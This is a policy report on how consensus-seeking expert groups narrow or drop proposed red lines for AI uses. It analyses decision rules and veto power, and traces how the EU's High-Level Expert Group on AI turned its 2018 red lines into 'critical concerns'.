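# How consensus-seeking expert bodies handle red lines for dangerous AI uses

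## What are red lines for AI, and what counts as weakening one?

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that rules out a use or behaviour of AI whatever its benefits in a particular case. Governments and companies often ask groups of experts to propose such limits. Many of these groups work by consensus, which means they adopt a text when no member maintains an objection, even if some members dislike it. Many also include company representatives, and some of those companies build the systems in question. A proposed ban can therefore need the assent of people it would bind, and it may be narrowed or dropped. We need fixed definitions of a red line and of weakening one to find out how often this happens and whether company members, the decision rule or the group's mandate accounts for it.

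The idea of red lines is older than AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a technical workshop, traces it to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines all rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition "rather than managed mitigation".

In AI, red lines cover both what people do with a system and what a system does by itself. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems as examples of the second kind. A ban on a use applies to the user, while a ban on a behaviour in practice falls on the developer, who has to show that the system will not do the forbidden thing. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate concentrates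 on dangerous capabilities, and developers are expected to prove that a model lacks them before it reaches the market. This approach fits poorly with the twenty jurisdictions' existing rules.

### Red lines, thresholds, principles and balancing tests

Government social scoring, in which the state rates people's conduct and rewards or penalises them accordingly, is a standard example of a red line on use. In the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, UNESCO's member states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring. They made no exceptions, but the Recommendation isn't legally binding. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a binding ban, backed by heavy fines, but it is narrower. It applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did. Someone has to judge what is disproportionate,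 so even a red line in law can require some weighing.

Unlike a red line, a risk threshold marks a level of danger or capability at which further duties begin, and a developer who meets those duties may continue. Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, promising to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The second promise is a prohibition, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards suffice.

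Principles set a general direction without specifying what is forbidden. Few people would dispute the OECD's 2019 principle that those who build and run AI should respect human rights, but few could say which products it forbids. The distinction between principles and red lines can blur. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution by consensus. La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) reported that under the resolution, any AI application that does not respect human rights must be banned. This is a ban, like a red line, but it is as general as a principle because each state still has to work out which applications it covers.

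Under a balancing test, whether a use is allowed depends on the case. European data protection law allows a company to process personal data for its "legitimate interests" unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. A shop might pass this test if it films its aisles to deter theft but fail if it uses the cameras to rate its staff. Much of the weakening described in later sections is a change from a red line to a threshold, a principle or a balancing test, often while the text still covers the same subject.

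### The bodies that give the advice

Multi-stakeholder bodies draw their members from companies, civil society, academia and sometimes government. A public authority may appoint the members, as the European Commission did for its 52-member expert group on AI in 2018, or an organiser may simply invite them. The Future Society, the nonprofit behind *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), invited more than 140 people from government, industry, civil society and academia to London in December 2025. The recommendations of such groups are not binding, but they have influence because a legislator who adopts a text that both companies and their critics have accepted can expect less opposition.

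A scientific advisory committee is a group of specialists whom a public authority appoints to assess evidence. The European Food Safety Authority, for instance, selects panel members through open calls and requires them to declare their interests. After its panels assess a risk, the European Commission and the member states decide how to respond. They may depart from the advice, though in some procedures they must then give reasons.

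In an intergovernmental assessment, governments commission scientists to review the research and then have a say in the result. For the UN's climate panel, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, a bureau elected by governments selects among them, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The assessment binds no state, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a hybrid, in that the General Assembly appoints its members but they serve in a personal capacity. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

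Groups of government experts are the closest of these bodies to lawmaking. Each state sends delegates, usually diplomats and military or legal specialists instructed by their government, as in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The group reports to the states that are party to a treaty, and those states may negotiate a new protocol based on the report. A protocol binds the states that ratify it, so delegates have more reason to fight over wording than members of a multi-stakeholder group do.

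### A scale of weakening

In later sections, "weakening" means any change between drafts that makes a prohibition narrower, vaguer or optional, or removes it. Suppose a first draft reads "Governments must not use AI to score citizens." The table shows how each form of weakening could change that sentence.

| Form | What a later draft might contain | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Added qualifier | "Governments must not use AI to score citizens on a large scale without a legal basis." | A narrower ban, which a government can escape by passing a law |
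| Move to a footnote or optional annex | The original sentence, in an annex that signatories may choose to adopt | The full wording, without the duty |
| Deferral to further study | "The scoring of citizens requires further work." | No ban for now, and a promise to return to it |
| Renaming as a "concern" | "The scoring of citizens raises serious concerns." | A topic, with no rule attached |
| Deletion | No sentence on the matter | Nothing, and no sign that anyone proposed a ban |

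The order runs roughly from changes that preserve the most of a red line to those that preserve the least. But a qualifier can weaken a ban more than moving it to an annex would, and a deferral that names a date and a responsible body may lead to a better ban. Moratoriums are hard to place. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes a consultation whose participants wanted uses that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights to face either a prohibition or a moratorium. A moratorium is a qualifier of time if it replaces a permanent ban, but it strengthens the text if it replaces a promise of further study.

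### Comparing drafts

One can detect weakening by comparing the same clause across dated versions of a document and checking who is bound, which act is forbidden, whether the verb is "must", "should" or "may", what exceptions there are, and where the clause appears. Its position matters because moving a clause can weaken it even if the wording stays the same.

Judging whether a red line has been weakened requires reading the text itself, because accounts of a text easily go wrong. A small example is the coverage of a speech on AI that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave on 7 September 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Türk named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The UN's own transcript, in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63* (2026), is patchy but contains none of those names, and Türk also names nobody in Citizen Digital's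 account, *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*.

Drafts show when a clause changed, but seldom who wanted the change. Finding that out requires written comments, minutes or members' recollections, and members who lost an argument may have more reason to talk about it than those who won. Comparing drafts can also miss early weakening, because a ban that was raised in a meeting and dropped before anyone wrote it down won't appear in any draft. It can exaggerate weakening if the drafters made the first draft stricter than they expected the final text to be.

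Whether a red line appears weakened or strengthened can depend on which text it is compared with. The AI Act's ban on social scoring looks weak next to UNESCO's unqualified sentence on the practice. But it is broader than the ban in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, which covered scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. The final law covers companies as well.

### Weakening or correction?

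Narrowing a ban sometimes makes it workable. In 1995, states agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, quotes the article, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses. Armies also use lasers to measure distance and guide munitions, and some of these can injure an eye. A ban on every laser capable of blinding would have covered them too, and it is hard to imagine the major military powers signing it.

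Another phrase in the article has the opposite effect. The ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's "sole combat function" or one of several, so a state cannot avoid it by giving the weapon a second purpose. The wording still does not protect a soldier whom a rangefinder happens to blind.

The laser case suggests asking of any new qualifier whether the conduct that prompted the proposal is still forbidden, whether supporters of the change can name an innocent case that the old wording would have caught, and whether a breach becomes easier or harder for an outsider to prove. An exception for scoring "with a legal basis" does badly on all three, since a government that wants to score its citizens can legislate first. A definition of "scoring" that excludes school marks and tax audits does well.

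Both edits narrow the text, so both count as weakening under the definition above. Whether they removed anything of value is a separate judgement. If we counted only the changes we disapproved of, the count would mostly reflect our own views.

### The Global Call and its deadline

On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York. Its signatories urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the more than 200 signatories included ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state, and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Support for red lines therefore extends beyond the industry's critics to some of its senior staff, although their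 signatures do not commit their employers.

The campaign's examples of possible red lines included social scoring and mass surveillance, as CoinGeek reported. Its later workshops converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and lethal autonomous weapons. Neither social scoring nor mass surveillance is on the second list. That list records shared areas, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* attributes the absence of mass surveillance to this rather than to any change in the campaign's position. A treaty limited to the shared areas would still leave both out. Its negotiators would also find little national practice to draw on in the areas where the potential harm is gravest.

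A year after the launch, in a speech on 7 September, Türk asked the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to come together "around agreed red lines". In an open letter a week later, he objected that no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) lists three measures from the letter: incident reporting, checks on what AI systems can do, and human rights due diligence. A company could meet all of these duties of care without giving up any particular use of AI.

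On 22 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models) and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

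On 24 September, two of the Call's three organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with AI Safety Connect. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Scientists had proposed a red line on this in 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, under which no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The 2026 statement asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely", under a common threshold that independent bodies would verify. Citing the end-of-2026 target, it urges governments to open negotiations "now".

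The scale applies only loosely here, because these are separate documents by overlapping groups, not successive drafts. Still, the request changed from red lines by a fixed date to a threshold and the start of talks. Company votes cannot explain the change, because the organisations that signed were mostly civil society and research groups. The organisers may have reduced their request to what governments might still accept with three months left. They may also have thought that a threshold enforced by an inspector would restrain companies more than a flat ban without one, which would make the change closer to a correction. Their complaint that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" is some evidence for the second explanation.

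Governments had reached no such agreement by late November 2026, and with five weeks of the year left, they were almost certain to miss the Call's deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. That would be almost eleven months after the Call's deadline, and a framework for managing risks need not forbid anything.

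## What does a consensus rule do to a proposed ban?

Under majority rule, a ban passes if more than half the members vote for it, and a company that dislikes it has to find allies. Under unanimity, every member has to vote in favour, so a single refusal stops it. People often confuse consensus with unanimity, but under consensus nobody votes. In *Comment s'arrêtent les décisions collectives ?*, an interview with Novak, the French sociologist Philippe Urfalino describes the usual sequence. After some discussion, a person with authority, often the chair, proposes what seems to be the result. If nobody objects, the proposal becomes the decision. If somebody does, even very discreetly, the discussion resumes until a proposal meets no objection or the group breaks up without a decision.

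Some members stay silent in such a meeting because they approve and see no need to say so. Others are unsure or defer to colleagues who know more, and others disagree but have no argument that the rest would accept. Nobody has to find out how many members are in each group. Members may also misdescribe the rule they are following. Urfalino found that the French commission for licensing medicines worked this way until about 2000, although its members thought their rule was unanimity.

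If an expert group reports that it agreed by consensus to forbid five uses of AI, we learn that no member kept up an objection to those five. We learn even less about a use missing from the list, because one member may have blocked it or forty may have.

### The default

A consensus rule favours whoever is content with the default, meaning what happens to a clause if the group cannot agree. A single objector can block a proposal to add a ban on social scoring to a draft, but if the ban is already in the text and the group needs consensus to remove it, one supporter is enough to keep it. Most advisory groups start from a blank page, as do treaty negotiations such as the UN talks on autonomous weapons, so their default is no ban.

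World trade law shows how much the default matters under a consensus rule. Before 1995, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if the member states adopted it by consensus, so the losing state could block it. Since then, the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have had to adopt a ruling unless they decide by consensus to reject it, which the winning state has a strong reason to block.

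In an expert group the default is often unclear, and a chair can shift it without saying so. If the chair circulates a text that includes the ban and asks for comments, opponents have to argue for removing it. Marking the same sentence "not yet agreed" means that supporters have to argue for including it.

### The arithmetic of many members

Suppose each of a group's *n* members independently objects to a given clause with probability *p*. The clause survives only if nobody objects, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If each of the 52 members of the European Commission's expert group had a 2% chance of objecting, a clause would survive with probability 0.98<sup>52</sup>, or about 35%. Five such clauses would all survive about 0.5% of the time.

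| Chance that a given member objects | One clause, 12 members | One clause, 52 members | Five clauses, 52 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% | 77% | 27% |
| 1% | 89% | 59% | 7% |
| 2% | 78% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 54% | 7% | almost nil |

If each of 52 people has a 2% chance of objecting, the expected number of objectors is about one. A majority vote would easily pass the clause, but under consensus it fails about two times in three.

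Members from the same industry tend to object to the same things, so their objections are not independent, as the calculation assumes. For a given chance of objection per member, this correlation makes a clause more likely to survive. In the extreme case, where all 52 members object together or not at all, a 2% chance of objection leaves the clause a 98% chance of survival. Objections are also correlated across clauses. If members object independently of one another, but anyone who would block one ban would block all five, the chance that all five survive is 35%, the same as for a single ban, rather than 0.5%.

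The value of *p* also varies among members. It may be close to zero for most of them and close to one for the company whose main product the ban would outlaw. In that case, the outcome depends on who is invited, and the size of the group hardly matters. Earlier objections also make later ones more likely, since a second objector takes less of a risk than the first. Finally, the formula gives the odds only for the original sentence, but drafters respond to objections by rewriting, and the committee usually ends up with a different sentence that the objectors can accept.

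### Veto players and drafters

Political scientists have a more general theory of blocking. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. Examples include a president who must sign a law and each chamber of a parliament that must pass it. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's profile *George Tsebelis*, change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, more united internally and further apart in their views. Because the theory concerns the pace of change more than its direction, veto players would make an existing ban hard to repeal, just as they make a new one hard to adopt.

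A number line can illustrate how the veto, the default and drafting interact. Let 0 be no ban and 10 a ban without exceptions. A campaigner wants 8 and a company wants 2, and each will accept any text at least as close to their own position as the default is. If the default is 0, the company will accept anything up to 4, so a campaigner who drafts the text can get 4. If the company drafts, it will propose 2, and the campaigner will accept that as better than no ban. Now let the default be 8, because the ban is already in the text. The campaigner will reject any softer version, so the text stays at 8 whoever drafts. In this example, changing who drafts moves the result by two points when the default is 0, while raising the default from 0 to 8 moves it by at least four.

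The drafter should have considerable power under consensus, because members do not choose between rival texts as voters do. They consider one proposal at a time and either reject it or let it pass, so a member who would have preferred stricter wording may never see it. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of power in the 1970s, in work on controlled agendas cited in an Independent Institute review of Tsebelis's later book.

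Adding a second company that wants 3 makes no difference on this number line, because it would accept anything up to 6 and the first company already limits the text to 4. Adding one that wants 1 lowers the limit to 2, and adding a member who wants no ban lowers it to 0, so the most reluctant member sets the limit. A group in which companies hold a tenth of the seats may agree on no stronger a ban than one in which they hold half, though having more companies makes it more likely that one of them is very reluctant. Under majority rule, their share of the seats would matter much more.

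Supporters of a ban also have a veto, since they can block any report that omits it. Whether their threat is credible depends on who would lose more if there were no report. A company that is happy with current law loses nothing, while a campaigner loses the bans the group has already accepted. If lawmakers are ready to write harsher rules should the experts fail to agree, the company has more to lose than the campaigner.

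A threat to leave can work under any decision rule. If a majority outvotes a large developer, the developer can resign, call the result unrealistic and ignore it. The group then has a stricter text that is less likely to change what the company does. Civil society members can also walk out, and the group can then no longer claim to speak for more than industry. The strength of either threat depends on what the group would lose. Replacing consensus with a vote therefore reduces a company's power but doesn't end it.

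Groups often reach consensus on a ban by making its wording vague. For example, "Governments must not use AI to score citizens" could become "Governments must not use AI to score citizens unfairly." A firm that sells scoring software can accept the new sentence because it considers its product fair, and a campaigner can accept it because they believe all such scoring is unfair. This postpones the dispute until a regulator or a court settles it, if one ever does. Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, observes that decisions made without a vote leave more room for interpretation about what the group decided, which partly reduces their binding force.

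### Can one member really block a ban?

Krick thinks an objection often doesn't stop a clause, although the arithmetic and the number line both assume it does. Many groups that work by consensus can fall back on a majority vote, which lets the others outvote a lone objector. In June 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, threatened to veto the European Council's choice of Commission president. The leaders approved the candidate by a qualified majority vote, with only Cameron and Hungary's Viktor Orbán voting against. Whether a company has a veto therefore depends on whether the group's rules allow a vote when consensus fails, and whether the group ever holds one. The WTO's rules provide for a vote, but in practice its members don't use it.

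Even where there is no such fallback, someone who objects at the end without a new argument is likely to meet with contempt, because members expect to hear objections while they discuss the text. Krick describes agreement as reinforcing itself, so that each sign of acceptance makes the next refusal harder. A ban may therefore be fairly safe once it reaches the last meeting and more at risk earlier, when a member can question a clause without seeming to obstruct. If that is right, bans should disappear between early drafts more often than at the final adoption.

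Some members can also block a proposal more easily than others. In the WTO, a state's ability to hold out tends to increase with its size and importance in trade. In expert committees, it depends more on standing and skill in argument, and an objection blocks a proposal only if colleagues accept the reasons as valid. Urfalino heard members of the French medicines commission defend this inequality on the grounds that a specialist in the disease should have more influence than a non-specialist.

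AI specialists often work for AI companies. If the relevant data are confidential, it is hard to contradict an engineer who says that no developer could comply with a ban. A small charity that thinks the text is too weak has no comparable fact to offer. Consensus may well therefore give some company members more power than they would have if every member held an equal veto, and give most other members less.

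### Experiments on unanimity

Most theory and experiments on consensus rules concern juries and small groups of strangers, and they examine formal unanimity more often than silent consent. They are still the best controlled evidence on how people behave when one refusal can block a decision.

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) built a model in which requiring unanimity makes jurors object too rarely. Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, in which case they have probably seen signs of guilt. A juror who privately leans towards innocence takes this into account and may vote to convict too. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, each juror's impression is right 70% of the time, and jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. In the model's equilibrium, where no juror gains by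 voting differently, a juror who leans towards innocence votes to convict 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% in a jury of six.

The unanimous jury of three then convicts an innocent defendant 14% of the time, against 22% under majority rule. With six jurors, unanimity convicts the innocent more often, 19% of the time against 7% when four votes are enough. It also acquits the guilty more often, 48% of the time against 26%.

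A proposed ban is like a conviction in a jury trial, because it needs everyone's support and fails by default. On this model, experts who doubt a ban will often support it anyway, reasoning that so many informed colleagues are unlikely to be wrong. The survival formula would then overstate the risk that the ban fails.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the model on groups of three and six people, who decided by majority or by unanimity, with or without deliberation before the vote. Individuals behaved roughly as the theory predicts, and under unanimity a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. But contrary to the theory, groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. For the groups that did not deliberate, both findings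 fit a model in which people make mistakes, but make worse ones less often. Under unanimity, one stray vote is enough to acquit, so random errors can prevent wrongful convictions. They would also block some bans that a group had good reason to adopt, as the survival formula implies.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* answers the theory by adding communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. If a split jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, one juror's vote can matter when all the others favour acquittal as well as when they all favour conviction, so jurors have less reason to vote against their own impressions. For an expert group, the closest equivalent to a mistrial is deferral to further study, provided that somebody does take the question up again.

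The main difficulty in applying the model to AI is that its jurors all want a correct verdict and differ only in what they have seen. That may be true of two academics who disagree about whether emotion recognition works. But a company that would lose a product objects in order to protect it, so other members' support for a ban gives it no reason to stop objecting.

Decision rules also affect who talks. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group discussed how to redistribute money its members would earn later in the session, then decided by secret ballot under either majority rule or unanimity. An equal share of the talking time would have been 20%. A woman alone among four men took 13.0% under majority rule and 17.9% under unanimity. The difference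 was larger for a man alone among four women, who took 18.3% under majority rule and 28.9% under unanimity. The women in his group averaged 20.4% each under majority rule and 17.8% under unanimity.

Group members also saw people who talked more as more influential. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant also analyzed interruptions in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*. Under majority rule, outnumbered women received more negative interruptions than positive ones, and both they and others saw them as less influential, whereas under unanimity they received more positive interruptions than negative ones.

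Unanimity therefore favored outnumbered men, who needed no help, as much as outnumbered women. If the same holds for outnumbered interests, it would help a few campaigners among many companies, or the reverse. That is a guess, because the experiment varied sex, not interests, and the participants had no employers to answer to. Other research is less encouraging about discussion in general. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

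### The case for consensus, and for company members

A majority could write stricter bans, but an expert group's recommendations aren't binding, so those bans might not be followed. As Krick notes, consensus usually brings more of the group behind a decision than a majority vote does, and members who have spent months exchanging reasons have some reason to treat the result as their own. A company that let a ban pass will also find it awkward to lobby against it.

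If a ban passes by silent consent, a member who kept quiet can later say they never really supported it. Krick therefore expects people to feel less committed under silent consent than under a unanimous vote, which puts each member on record. A group that wants its company members to comply would do better to ask each of them for an explicit yes.

Technical knowledge is a stronger argument for including companies. For example, a group might propose a ban on AI systems that start copies of themselves without human approval. Ordinary cloud software starts extra copies of a program whenever traffic rises, and an AI service may run on such software. An engineer from a company that operates such a service would notice the problem in the first draft, and the group could then correct the draft by limiting the ban to copying that escapes the operator's control. Without the engineer, the group might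 publish a ban that every provider breaks daily and that regulators soon ignore.

But a group can get this knowledge without giving the company a say in the decision. It can call engineers as witnesses, or publish a draft and invite comments. Engineers who are members do see a sentence before anyone is attached to it, and they may speak more frankly in private than in a public comment. Those are reasons to have them at the meetings, but not to drop the ban if an engineer remains unconvinced.

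Some philosophers defend consensus on principle, whatever its results. *The defence and limits of consensual democracy* draws on African political thought, in which the more or less standard view is that a statute should normally need some kind of unanimous agreement among elected legislators. The argument rests on an ethic of community and is persuasive for a parliament, whose members together represent everybody. But expert groups are unelected, and people whom an AI system might score or watch may have no one in the group to withhold consent on their behalf.

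### Agreement that shows its disagreements

In Urfalino's view, groups often decide by consensus to hide their divisions. Nobody leaves as a winner or a loser, which helps in a village or a party whose members have to go on living or working together. But hiding divisions makes advice to a government worse, because a lawmaker who reads that a group "agreed" on a weak clause cannot tell whether the experts thought a stricter one was a mistake or whether just two of them refused it.

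Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, deny that a group of scientists needs unanimity to speak with authority. They argue that a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority the others cannot dismiss improves that quality. Requiring unanimity or near-unanimity distorts the discussion and gives the group a reason to conceal how divided it is. They instead propose "deliberative acceptance", in which the members jointly let a conclusion stand as the group's position and those who still disagree do not have to pretend otherwise. Because a persistent minority no longer prevents the group from speaking, the group can report accurately who disagrees and about what.

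Under this approach, a group could recommend a ban to lawmakers and report that nine of its 52 members opposed it, with their reasons. Members would only have to accept that the text states what the group concluded, even if they disagreed with it.

Beatty and Moore wrote about scientific conclusions, though, and dissenters can have more to lose from a ban. A scientist who thinks an estimate is too high loses little by letting it stand, but a company that lets a ban stand, even with its objection printed beside it, may lose a market when the legislature acts on the ban. The company therefore has reason to refuse the procedure itself. The procedure also doesn't settle which position is the default. That is easy to decide when forty-three members disagree with nine, but if the group splits evenly, someone still has to decide whether to present the ban as the group's position with a dissent attached,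 or as the dissent.

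## What happened to the red lines in the European Union's expert group on AI?

In June 2018 the European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) and asked it for voluntary ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and for policy and investment recommendations for the EU's institutions and member states. An early version of the guidelines contained a list of red lines that the published version left out. The drafts confirm this removal, but not everything that participants later said about it.

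### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The group first met on 28 June 2018 and had until the end of the year to produce a draft. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, took on the task of defining what nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they had marked out forbidden areas, including citizen scoring, automated facial identification, AI systems that operate in disguise, and research on autonomous weapons.

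The law firm Freshfields, which had taken part in workshops held by the group, quotes from a leaked early draft. The draft's heading was "Red Lines for the application of AI", and it described the listed applications as ones that "should not happen on EU-territory". Under that wording, no benefit could outweigh the objection, so this was a red line in the strict sense, although the document was voluntary and would have bound nobody. The quotations don't show how the drafters worded each item on the list.

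On 18 December 2018 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for consultation. The draft still had a list, but under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". Above it, the members wrote that they "did not reach agreement" on the extent to which these areas raised concerns, asked the public for input, and warned that they might shorten the list. The subsection on long-term risks had its own notice, which described the discussions as "highly controversial".

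On the scale of weakening set out earlier, this counts as renaming the red lines as a "concern", with some deferral, and it gave each side something to accept.

The section also had qualifiers. Its heading on scoring reads "Normative & Mass Citizen Scoring without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights". A government could avoid that description by scoring people on only one aspect of life, scoring only a few people, or getting them to tick a consent box. The phrase "in deviation of Fundamental Rights" is circular, because scoring that violates fundamental rights is already unlawful in the EU. Under the heading, the members wrote that large-scale moral scoring by public authorities "endangers" freedom and autonomy, "especially" if it is disproportionate and has no legitimate purpose disclosed to the public. They asked for transparency and, ideally, an opt-out for narrower scoring, such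 as marks in schools.

Five pages earlier, in a list of fundamental rights, the same draft includes a sentence without any of these conditions: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." A campaigner and a government could each have quoted the draft in their favour. Perhaps the members who argued over the list of concerns paid less attention to this sentence because it was in a paragraph on voting and access to public documents.

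The other items varied in strictness. On covert AI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that a human "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, but a developer could meet this requirement by letting people ask. On identification, the group accepted that detecting fraud or terrorist financing can justify identifying people. It also noted that consumers often consent without thinking, and called for new ways for people to give verifiable consent.

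The group listed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, only as a concern. Its members worried about an uncontrollable arms race, among other things, but added that such weapons can reduce collateral damage. Yet they also supported a European Parliament resolution of 12 September 2018. Metzinger and another member of the group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, recall in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the resolution passed by 566 votes to 47 and called for negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit these weapons.

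### What remained in April 2019

The draft drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final text no longer included the notices of disagreement, and the members had moved the critical concerns from the first chapter, on ethical purpose, to a closing section after the practical checklist, where the concerns followed examples of beneficial AI.

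| Use or risk | Draft of December 2018 | Guidelines of April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Raises strong concerns unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly warrants it | Existing law must clearly warrant it, and any consent must be meaningful and verified |
| Covert AI | People must know that they face a machine, or be able to find out | Nearly the same duty, with "should" for "has to" |
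| Citizen scoring, in the list of concerns | Large-scale moral scoring by public authorities endangers autonomy | The warning covers private actors too, and any scoring needs a clear justification |
| Systematic scoring by government, in the list of rights | Never | No such sentence |
| Autonomous weapons | Grave concerns, a possible benefit, and support for Parliament's resolution | The concerns and the support, without the possible benefit |
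| Long-term risks | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI, each with an explanatory note | A short general paragraph, with the examples in one footnote |

The second published version omits the unqualified sentence on government scoring. In its place, the paragraph on citizens' rights has a general remark that AI could harm those rights and that they need safeguards. This is the clearest weakening between the two versions.

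The section on long-term risks was cut nearly as much. A paragraph calling for regular assessment of such risks stayed in the main text, so Klöver and Fanta slightly overstate the cut when they report that the section disappeared completely except for a footnote. Only the footnote identifies the risks the group had argued about. It lists strong AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible examples, with the caveat that many members consider them unrealistic.

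Other changes made the text stricter. The December warning about large-scale moral scoring covered only public authorities, but the April version also covered companies. The members removed the argument that autonomous weapons might spare civilians, and they strengthened the requirement of a legal basis for identification. The group had given up the red lines before the public saw any official text, and it made these stricter changes after publication. Public comments may have contributed. Members may also have stopped objecting to strict wording once it appeared under a heading that forbade nothing.

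Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles, which is wrong if taken literally. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a passage saying that some fundamental rights "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", with human dignity as the example. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form". The group added its section on trade-offs because commenters had asked what to do when two principles conflict.

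Metzinger's complaint still holds for uses, because the passage names no application that violates dignity. A company that wants to sell software for rating job applicants by their facial expressions has to decide for itself whether an acceptable trade-off exists, and it has an interest in finding one. In this report's terms, the group replaced several red lines with one absolute principle.

### Who removed them?

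Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Klöver and Fanta also count the lobbying associations as industry, which brings its share to 26, half the group. They count four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. They say the German software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by an employee, by the trade association Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

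Metzinger blamed the many industry representatives for getting the words "red lines" removed from the document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Digitaleurope, whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

Both accounts come from participants who lost the argument, and the drafts don't show who asked for the change. Metzinger's and Pachl's accounts do agree, and the two came to the group from different fields. But Bergmann, who worked for a company, had helped draw up the forbidden areas, so the industry members were not all on one side from the start.

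On the long-term risks, however, Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in. The article quotes neither of them on this and doesn't name its source. It also mentions that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board, so academic and industry members were less clearly divided than the head count suggests.

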